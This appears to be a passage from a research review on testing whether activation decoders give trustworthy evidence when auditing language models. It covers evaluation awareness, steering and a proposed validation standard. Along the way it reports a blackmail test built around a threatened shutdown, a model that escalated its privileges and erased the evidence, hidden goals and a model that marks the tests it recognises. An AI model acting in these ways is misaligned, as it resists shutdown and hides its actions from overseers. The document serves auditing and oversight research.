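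The blackmail test comes closest here to having a known answer, because the model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected an evaluation. In the test, the model learns that an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut it down, and the researchers check whether it threatens to expose him. The model stated its suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected awareness of being tested. Sampling explains part of the gap. If the suspicion takes up 25 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about two thirds of the time. But the autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention awareness even at tokens next to the open statement.

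Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare conditions. A score of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time.

Šekrst and Geld have a more basic objection. The experiments show that some state differs between tests and ordinary use, but that state could encode artificial wording or a benchmark's format instead of a belief that the model is being tested. It would then respond to all these changes just as the belief would. Some descriptions counted as showing awareness fit this reading well. One mentioned a "GPQA-style question", after a benchmark of difficult science questions, but a model could recognise that style without suspecting a test.

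The researchers partly answer the objection with a control that uses real conversations Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful. These resemble safety tests in content, but measured awareness was low there too, so harmful content alone doesn't trigger the measure. The researchers could check whether format does by using real conversations in which students paste in exam questions. If those scored as high as the benchmark, the decoder would be detecting exam format.

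### Steering a model with an edited description

Researchers can also test a description by changing it and observing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. If $z$ is the original description and $z_{\text{edit}}$ the edited one, the reconstructor $AR$ turns both into vectors. The difference between them becomes a steering vector, which the researchers add to the activation $h$ with strength $\alpha$:

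$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edit}}) - AR(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and a description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered with the difference only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model mostly ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked roughly half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

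This test can detect swapped words, which the reconstruction score cannot. If an autoencoder had swapped the meanings of "rabbit" and "mouse", editing "rabbit" to "mouse" would push the model towards rabbits. The result shows that the reconstructor maps these words to their ordinary meanings.

This result is weaker evidence that the original description was true. Steering the activation strongly enough towards mice might make the model write "mouse" even if it had planned no rhyme. A useful control would be to edit a statement known to be false, such as the same description's claim that the text contained a phrase about a white jacket, and check that nothing relevant changes. The researchers also tried replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, where they used a layer that earlier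 work had linked to planning.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have promoted that word. In another experiment, the edit didn't name the desired answer. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of a token at the end of the formula, averaged the resulting vectors, and steered with the average at that token. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, and it still always answered with a number. A random vector had less effect, so disturbing the activation doesn't fully explain the change.

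However, the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A vector from an equally large edit to an unrelated statement would also have been a stricter control than a random vector.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the vector may instead have had the same effect as adding a sentence to the prompt about even numbers being penalised. On either reading, the state affects which number the model chooses, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs.

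Šekrst and Geld still recommend the method for checking individual claims about what a state does. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, they would mark the claim as unverified, and if it does, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and observe what it does. This might leave few claims to test, because in Dingeto's audit of a released autoencoder, changing a specific claim noticeably affected the reconstruction only about 2 percent of the time.

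### Agreement with other methods

A description is also more credible if a method with different weaknesses supports it. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, like probes, cannot invent an explanation as a decoder can. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label each feature by examining the texts in which it is strongest. An attribution graph then estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

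Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to investigate a case where Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result. They had rigged the tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The graph supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

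Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The graph supports the claim about where the answer came from but doesn't test whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

Training data provided the most convincing confirmation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated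 prompts into English and left the answers untranslated, and they later found training data of this kind. The verbalizer had no access to that data, and the search could have found nothing.

Agreement is less informative when both methods detect the same broad topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported the descriptions, but that the descriptions were often more specific than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history would be consistent with a description that names the wrong king.

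Probes raise a further difficulty because different measures of evaluation awareness don't always agree. The probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* distinguished tests from ordinary prompts in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But their scores barely predicted which responses would mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than with a random direction. Still, in the models where this was tried, adding the probe's direction to the activations made them mention tests more often.

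The correlation is low partly because the models rarely mentioned a test. If a share $p$ of responses mention one, even a probe that ranked all of those responses above the rest would reach a correlation of only about $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. That is 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often (6.1 percent of responses) and 0.07 for the model that mentioned them least (0.17 percent). The study is therefore weak evidence that the probe and the models' statements reflect different things. It does show that a direction can influence what a model writes without being a reliable guide to a single response.

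### A model that marks the tests it recognises

An auditor needs to know whether a model recognised a test in a particular transcript, which comparisons between groups of transcripts can't establish. Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that provides a label for each prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most discussion of evaluations from the model's reasoning but kept the sign.

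These are the percentages of responses with the sign when the system prompt identified the model as one of that family:

| Prompts | No further information | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 |

The same exam questions produced the sign almost always or almost never, depending on one statement in the system prompt. Format alone can't explain this difference, so the result partly answers Šekrst and Geld's objection. But the model could still be following a rule about that statement without believing it.

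Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether other methods could predict the sign from activations just before the model began to reason. They tried linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes more likely. They built all three on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the sign means. The table gives the AUROC for the best of 10 probes, 22 lens measures and 18 oracle measures. EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying evaluation awareness, and BBH is a set of reasoning problems.

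| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The BBH scores are unreliable because the wording of the prompts, which begin with either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. Without BBH, the median scores are 0.53 for the probe, 0.66 for the lens and 0.56 for the oracle. These are probably still too high, because the researchers selected the best version of each method by its scores on the same prompts. The oracle's training added little. An untrained copy of the model, scored with its best measure, reached a median of 0.58 across all four sets, compared with 0.63 for the oracle.

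These methods did much worse here than in studies that compare tests with ordinary use, partly because the task is harder. Prompts within one benchmark share a format and often a subject, so a decoder can't succeed by recognising the benchmark. Another possible reason is that the model had not yet recognised the test when the researchers read its activations. A probe trained on the sign would show whether the activations contained the information.

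Donnelly and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders. If one scored well on this organism, that would be better evidence than the group comparisons, but it would cover only one kind of suspicion. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked that a question looked like a test question, but on prompts where that model had suspected someone of testing its behaviour, the sign was slightly less common than elsewhere. A decoder could therefore predict the sign perfectly and still miss the kind of suspicion that matters in the blackmail test.

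## What should a decoder pass before its output counts as evidence?

How much testing a decoder needs depends on what people do with its text. Bazzani and Mossing mention an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. An autoencoder described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. An auditor who rereads the logs because of this description might waste an hour if it is wrong. But the description alone can't support a statement in a safety report that the model meant to hide from its overseers, because that is a claim about intent.

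No published standard covers that whole range, but several cover parts of it.

### What existing proposals require

In their survey of brain-to-language decoding, Yang and colleagues list ten questions that readers should be able to answer about a result. Three concern the participant's task, live use and delays. The other seven apply to verbalizers with small changes:

| Question about a brain decoder | Equivalent for a verbalizer |
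|---|---|
| What outputs are possible, and what counts as success? | How many answers are possible, and how many attempts does the verbalizer get? |
| Is the test content new, or only the recording? | Are the prompts new, or the topics and kinds of secret too? |
| Does it work in other sessions and people? | Does it work on fine-tuned copies and later versions? |
| What does the recording add to cues and the language prior? | How do the null models score? |
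| How much comes from eye or muscle activity? | How much comes from recovered text? |
| How do results vary between participants? | What is the score for each target model? |
| Which results add new participants? | Which results add new target models? |

The last two rows are easy to neglect. Yang and colleagues cite an audit that repeated published methods for decoding inner speech from EEG. On average, decoding was statistically significant for only 36.1 percent of the participants in a dataset, and accuracy was lower than in the original studies. An average over target models could similarly hide that a decoder works on only some of them. Verbalizer researchers also reuse test models. Bazzani and Mossing took their secret-word models from the activation oracle study by Karvonen and colleagues, as did Bauer and colleagues, so their results aren't independent evidence that verbalizers can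 find secrets.

The survey sets no passing scores, but it gives a good rule for choosing controls. The information a control removes and the information it keeps must match the alternative explanation.

In the appendix to AObench, Bauer and colleagues recommend AUROC over accuracy for yes-or-no questions, at least 20 activations when comparing an oracle with a text reader, and repeated sampling for factual claims. They also advise researchers to check directly that a model without activations finds the task hard, and to read a new oracle's answers themselves as well as scoring them.

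Two of these recommendations can make an oracle look more useful than it is. AUROC measures how well the oracle's answers rank positive cases above negative ones, but an auditor has to decide when to believe a "Yes". Denamganaï points out a related problem with averaging scores calculated within each conversation, which allows a different threshold for every conversation, while a monitor in use has one threshold for all of them. Evaluations should therefore also report accuracy at a threshold chosen on other data. A longer window gives the oracle more text to recover, so researchers should choose its length before the test.

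Eftekharizadeh's standard is the strictest. It concerns whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on what caused the answer, but the same reasoning applies to decoders. An activation can contain information that influences nothing, and editing the activation can change the output for reasons unrelated to that information. Every positive result therefore needs a control that repeats the procedure but removes the identity of the variable being tested.

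Eftekharizadeh checks the results in a fixed order. First, the intervention's effect must differ reliably from zero. Then the control's effect must be less than half as large, and no more than a tenth of the change caused by altering the prompt itself. The comparison with the prompt change is needed because the ratio of the two effects becomes unstable when both are tiny. Finally, Eftekharizadeh compares the sizes of the edits, since two directions of equal length can remove very different amounts from an activation. In the one case that met all the criteria, the real edit was about three times as large as one control's and twelve times as large as the other's, so the edit's size might explain the result just as well as its content.

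*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more general null, in which researchers apply the same method to networks with randomised weights and count how often the resulting explanations fit as well as the explanation of the trained network. This would detect a verbalizer that produces convincing accounts of any network, but not text inversion, because randomising the weights also destroys the encoding of text that the verbalizer has learned to read.

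### A standard for four uses

The tests in this proposed standard come from published work, but the grouping by use and most of the failure conditions are new, and nobody has yet tried the standard as a whole. Each use in the table also requires the tests in the rows above it.

| Use | Nulls and baselines | Held-out conditions | Claim checks and interventions | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | No activation; activation from another input; leads from a transcript reader | New transcripts | Another method confirms or rejects each lead | Leads hold up no more often than the baselines' leads |
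| Stating facts about the input | Same nulls with equal attempts; decoder trained on shuffled pairs | New topics | Accuracy by type of claim; rivals that differ in one detail | Accuracy may be no better than the null, or lower than the user needs |
| Stating what a state encodes | Best text reader with the full transcript; target that lacks the fact | New kinds of content; new target models | Same text with a different state; probe; claim flipping with an independent reconstructor | The claim is as common when the state lacks the property |
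| Stating what a model is doing or intends | Behaviour predicted from the transcript; equal-sized edits fitted to scrambled labels | New situations | Changed circumstances; steering with an edited claim; rival motives | Behaviour doesn't change as predicted, or the control has at least half the effect |

The division between the last three uses and the requirement for closely matched rivals both follow Denamganaï's three kinds of truth. The text-only baselines and the targets without the fact come from Li and colleagues. The shuffled training pairs come from Jo and colleagues, who trained EEG models on noise. Shirakawa and colleagues showed why whole kinds of content have to be new. Torrielli and colleagues compared different models on the same text. The independent reconstructor comes from Dingeto, and the limit of half the effect comes from Eftekharizadeh.

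A failure in any row means "not established", which is also Eftekharizadeh's verdict: one test, with its particular layer, prompt and sample, did not support the claim. A pass likewise covers only one kind of claim under the tested conditions.

The requirement for treating a decoder's output as hypotheses is deliberately light. The decoder can be wrong most of the time and still be worth using, as long as its hypotheses hold up more often than those an auditor could get without activations.

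**Facts about the input.** Auditors usually have the input, so the main purpose of this row is to measure errors where the truth is available. The score should give little credit for statements that would fit almost any text. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim $c$ is by

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations for which the claim is true. With logarithms to base 2, a claim that fits every text is worth 0 bits, one that fits half of them is worth 1 bit, and one that fits one in a thousand is worth about 10. Researchers can estimate $\mu(c)$ by checking each claim against unrelated texts.

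The decisive test of a claim about what a state encodes is to vary whether the state has the property while keeping the text the same. The claim should appear when the state has the property and disappear when it doesn't. Outperforming a reader that is given only the text isn't sufficient, and it isn't strictly necessary either, since a state can encode something that is also obvious from the text.

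Reconstruction scores should also be compared with a text baseline. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor to rebuild activations from the last 12 tokens of the input instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, while their autoencoder that reads 12 consecutive activations reached about 0.8. A decoder may therefore be able to get much of a good score by quoting a short piece of the input.

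Claim flipping doesn't replace checking whether the claims are true. When Dingeto trained an autoencoder on an ordinary Pythia-160M model, 48 percent of the words the autoencoder stated about the context were grounded, but only 6 percent were true.

When a decoder describes what a model is doing or intends, Šekrst and Geld distinguish using the description only to predict behaviour from presenting it as evidence about the model. Its predictions are enough to judge it for prediction, but using it as evidence requires an intervention to check that the description agrees with what the activation state does.

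If the decoder is right that the model removed its traces to avoid detection, the model should clean up less when nobody could inspect the machine or when cleaning would not hide anything. If the model instead tidies up after any task, it should clean up the same amount in every case. Auditors should write down both predictions before running the new cases. If the model cleans up just as often after harmless tasks, the decoder's description does not count as evidence of intent, however well it matches the activation.

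### Sample size and repeated testing

A test with too few cases can't distinguish a weak decoder from a useless one. Suppose a decoder has to pick the true statement from a pair, so that chance is $p_0 = 0.5$, and its real success rate is $p_1$. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent probability of detecting the difference if the number of independent comparisons is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

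It takes about 47 comparisons to tell 70 percent from 50 percent, 194 to tell 60 percent from 50 percent, and 783 to tell 55 percent from 50 percent.

Denamganaï's test of single-claim rivals used 35 conversations, which is too few by this measure. If the true rate is 60 percent, a test of that size would reach significance only about a third of the time. About 125 similar conversations would give it 80 percent power. That is fewer than 194 because each conversation supplied several comparisons.

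Comparisons from the same conversation or model are not independent, however. If each group has $m$ comparisons and their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ comparisons are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten comparisons per model and a correlation of 0.2, 400 comparisons are worth about 143. Adding models helps more than adding prompts for the same models.

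Repeated testing causes the opposite problem, too many positive results. If any of 50 tokens can flag a transcript and each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the share of clean transcripts that get a flag is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

assuming that the false alarms are independent. In a collection of 10,000 transcripts, ten of which contain a real problem, a decoder that catches six of the ten would also flag about 487 clean ones. Only 1.2 percent of its flags would be correct.

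False alarms at nearby tokens tend to occur together, so treating tokens as independent tends to overestimate the false-alarm rate for whole transcripts. It is better to measure that rate directly on clean transcripts. To show with 95 percent confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, researchers need about 3,000 independent clean cases with no false alarms.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice of prompts. If researchers try 20 useless wordings of a question and test each at the 5 percent level, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one significant result, provided the tests are independent.

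### Fixing the analysis and reporting it

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) first recommends stating specific hypotheses that a test could refute. For a verbalizer, this means writing down the question, layer, positions, number of samples, scoring rule and failure condition before looking at the test data.

Eftekharizadeh used software to enforce a separate final test. A fixed rule divided 2,116 questions into 202 for developing the method, 298 for settling the remaining choices and 1,616 for the final test. The program drew its test sample from the 1,616, refused to repeat a completed run and closed the test after three planned runs. In one model, erasing the direction under test had a clear effect on the 298 questions used to settle choices. On the final test, the estimated effect had the opposite sign and its confidence interval included zero. Without the final test,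 the earlier effect might have looked like a positive finding.

Researchers should report every prompt and sample they ran, including empty answers and refusals. Bazzani and Mossing do this well for hidden knowledge about authors, plotting the result for each of 32 wordings. If they had reported only the best result, readers couldn't have known whether the advantage depended on that particular wording.

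The plan should also specify the measure, because someone who chooses it after seeing the results could pick one that favors a particular decoder. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison of three EEG decoders. The one with the highest word overlap (a BLEU-1 of 11.90) was exactly at chance when its text was used to pick the right sentence out of 24. Another had a lower overlap (8.98) but picked the right sentence 16.24 percent of the time.

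When a language model grades the output, people should check it for errors in both directions. Denamganaï first tested the judge on pairs of identical descriptions and on pairs in which one description was heavily corrupted. It labelled 97.5 percent of the identical pairs as the same and all of the corrupted pairs as different. The judge then confirmed a change of meaning in only 48 percent of the rivals that were supposed to contain one false claim, and the main results use only those. Without this filter, about half of the test might have compared a statement with a paraphrase of itself.

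Eftekharizadeh used a simple word detector to find explanations that mentioned the misleading expert. For one model, reading all 41 hits showed that six were wrong. Checking only the hits would not have revealed the mentions that the detector missed. A search through the explanations without a hit found eight among 8,464, and in seven of those the 48-token limit had cut off the explanation just before the relevant word.

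The judge can also refuse to grade a description. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 4 percent of the descriptions, and they passed those to a newer model. Leaving them out could bias the score if refusals are more common for sensitive subjects, which are often the ones an auditor cares about.

### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. A company has trained 40 shopping assistants that each secretly favour one of two suppliers, with 20 assistants for each supplier. There are ten conversations with each assistant. A verbalizer trained on the original model describes one activation per conversation, and a judge decides which supplier the description points to. If it points to neither, the judge picks at random.

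The developers announce that the verbalizer is right 91 percent of the time. They had tried 12 prompts and kept the best, and they counted a conversation as correct if any of five descriptions named the right supplier. An outside group repeats the work under the proposed standard:

| Test | Verbalizer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 12 prompts, any of five descriptions | 91% | None |
| One prompt chosen on other models, one description | 78% | 50% without the activation |
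| Same conversations against a text reader | 78% | 75% |
| Identical text for all assistants | 62% | 50% |
| Identical text, assistants with another kind of preference | 54% | 50% |
| Stated reason against a matched rival reason | 52% | 50% |
| Recommendations changed by an edited description | 30% | 18% with scrambled labels |

Choosing the prompt in advance and allowing only one description lowers the score by 13 points, to 78 percent. That is still well above the null, so the verbalizer uses the activations. But a language model that reads the conversations reaches 75 percent, because many assistants have already praised their supplier. The 95 percent interval for the three-point difference runs from −4 to 10, so the verbalizer has not been shown to do better than reading the conversations.

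The group then gives all 40 assistants the same ten texts, none of which names a supplier. Every text occurs equally often with each preference, so a text reader can only guess. The verbalizer scores 62 percent, 29 points below the announced score. The interval, corrected for repeated use of the same assistants, is 54 to 70 percent. This excludes chance, so the result is the first to support a claim about the state.

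The ability doesn't clearly extend to other preferences. On 40 assistants trained to favour expensive products over cheap ones, the interval is 46 to 62 percent. The verbalizer also gives reasons for the preferences, often mentioning a commission, but an independent reconstructor ranks the stated reason above a matched rival in only 100 of 194 comparisons.

Finally, the group edits the supplier's name in the descriptions and steers the assistants with the difference. This changes 30 percent of the recommendations. A control edit of the same size, fitted after scrambling the suppliers' names, changes 18 percent. That is 60 percent of the real edit's effect, above the limit of half, so the test does not establish the causal claim.

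For assistants trained in this way, the verbalizer's descriptions still give some information about which supplier a state encodes. If both kinds of error are equally common, one description multiplies the odds that the named supplier is the right one by $0.62/0.38 \approx 1.6$. An auditor who thought there was a 10 percent chance that an assistant favoured that supplier should raise that estimate to 15 percent. The announced 91 percent would have justified raising it to 53 percent.

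A linear probe scores 85 percent on the same texts, so the information was in the activations and the verbalizer missed much of it. A company that only wants to know which of these two suppliers an assistant favours should use the probe.

### Is the standard worth its cost?

**Such a standard may be too expensive.** Torrielli and colleagues note that training a new verbalizer for every fine-tuned copy of a model would cost more than the audit itself. A standard that required this would go unused. Bazzani and Mossing say that some of their auditing tests don't transfer to other models. For a model more capable than Qwen3-8B, researchers would have to find new hidden knowledge to test. The other auditing tests need only a model that sometimes follows misleading hints or invents missing information.

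Researchers can avoid much of the compute that validation requires. Most null models need no training, and the tests that take the least compute come first, so researchers can reject a decoder that fails to beat an empty input before running the larger tests. They can also validate a verbalizer once for each kind of claim and repeat a smaller set of tests on each new copy. Training on shuffled pairs still takes a lot of compute for large autoencoders, and developers who skip it should say so.

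Researchers should also weigh the effort of validation against the harm that acting on a wrong claim could do. Validation for the fourth use is worth the effort when a description could lead a developer to delay a release or approve a dangerous model, but not when a researcher is exploring a small model out of curiosity.

**A decoder used only to suggest hypotheses may not need validation.** This objection is largely right, and the first row of the standard reflects it. In Anthropic's investigation of replies in the wrong language, the descriptions only had to suggest where to look, because the training data provided the evidence. But leads take time to check, so a team can't know whether the decoder saves time without comparing it to another source of leads. If each lead takes two hours to check and one in 20 of the decoder's leads holds up, each finding takes 40 hours. If one in eight leads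 from reading transcripts holds up, each finding takes only 16 hours.

The objection also covers only the leads a decoder produces. It doesn't apply when auditors take a lack of suspicious descriptions as reassurance. Suppose a decoder's descriptions mention a hidden goal for 20 percent of the models that have one and 5 percent of those that don't. Finding no mention multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by $0.80/0.95 \approx 0.84$, which lowers a 10 percent probability only to about 8.6 percent. An auditor who hasn't measured how often the decoder misses real cases can't draw even that conclusion.

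**A probe or a direct question may take less work.** A probe is often better once an auditor knows exactly what to look for. Dingeto compared a probe with the verbalizer on the Pythia model trained to keep chosen words readable. When both recovered the same share of those words, about 80 percent of the probe's statements were correct, compared with 56 to 63 percent of the verbalizer's. Bauer and colleagues likewise advise developers to aim for the performance of a probe.

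A verbalizer can still suggest a property that nobody had thought of, and the auditor can then train a probe for it. The verbalizer's errors do little harm here because the probe provides the decisive test.

Asking the model directly takes almost no effort, so it should normally come first. Bauer and colleagues accept that in many settings people can learn as much by reading a model's written reasoning as by using an oracle. They expect oracles to be most useful for open-ended questions, such as why a model changed its mind, and for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down. Direct questions fail when a model conceals something or can't put it into words, as with Qwen3-8B's hidden knowledge about authors.

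The small inverter from *Faithful Activation Verbalization* offers another comparison that takes little compute. If the text it recovers supports the same answer that a more compute-intensive verbalizer gives, the auditor has little reason to think the verbalizer does more than invert text. If it doesn't, the inverter may have missed something in the activation, so the auditor still needs a test in which the text stays the same and the model's state changes.
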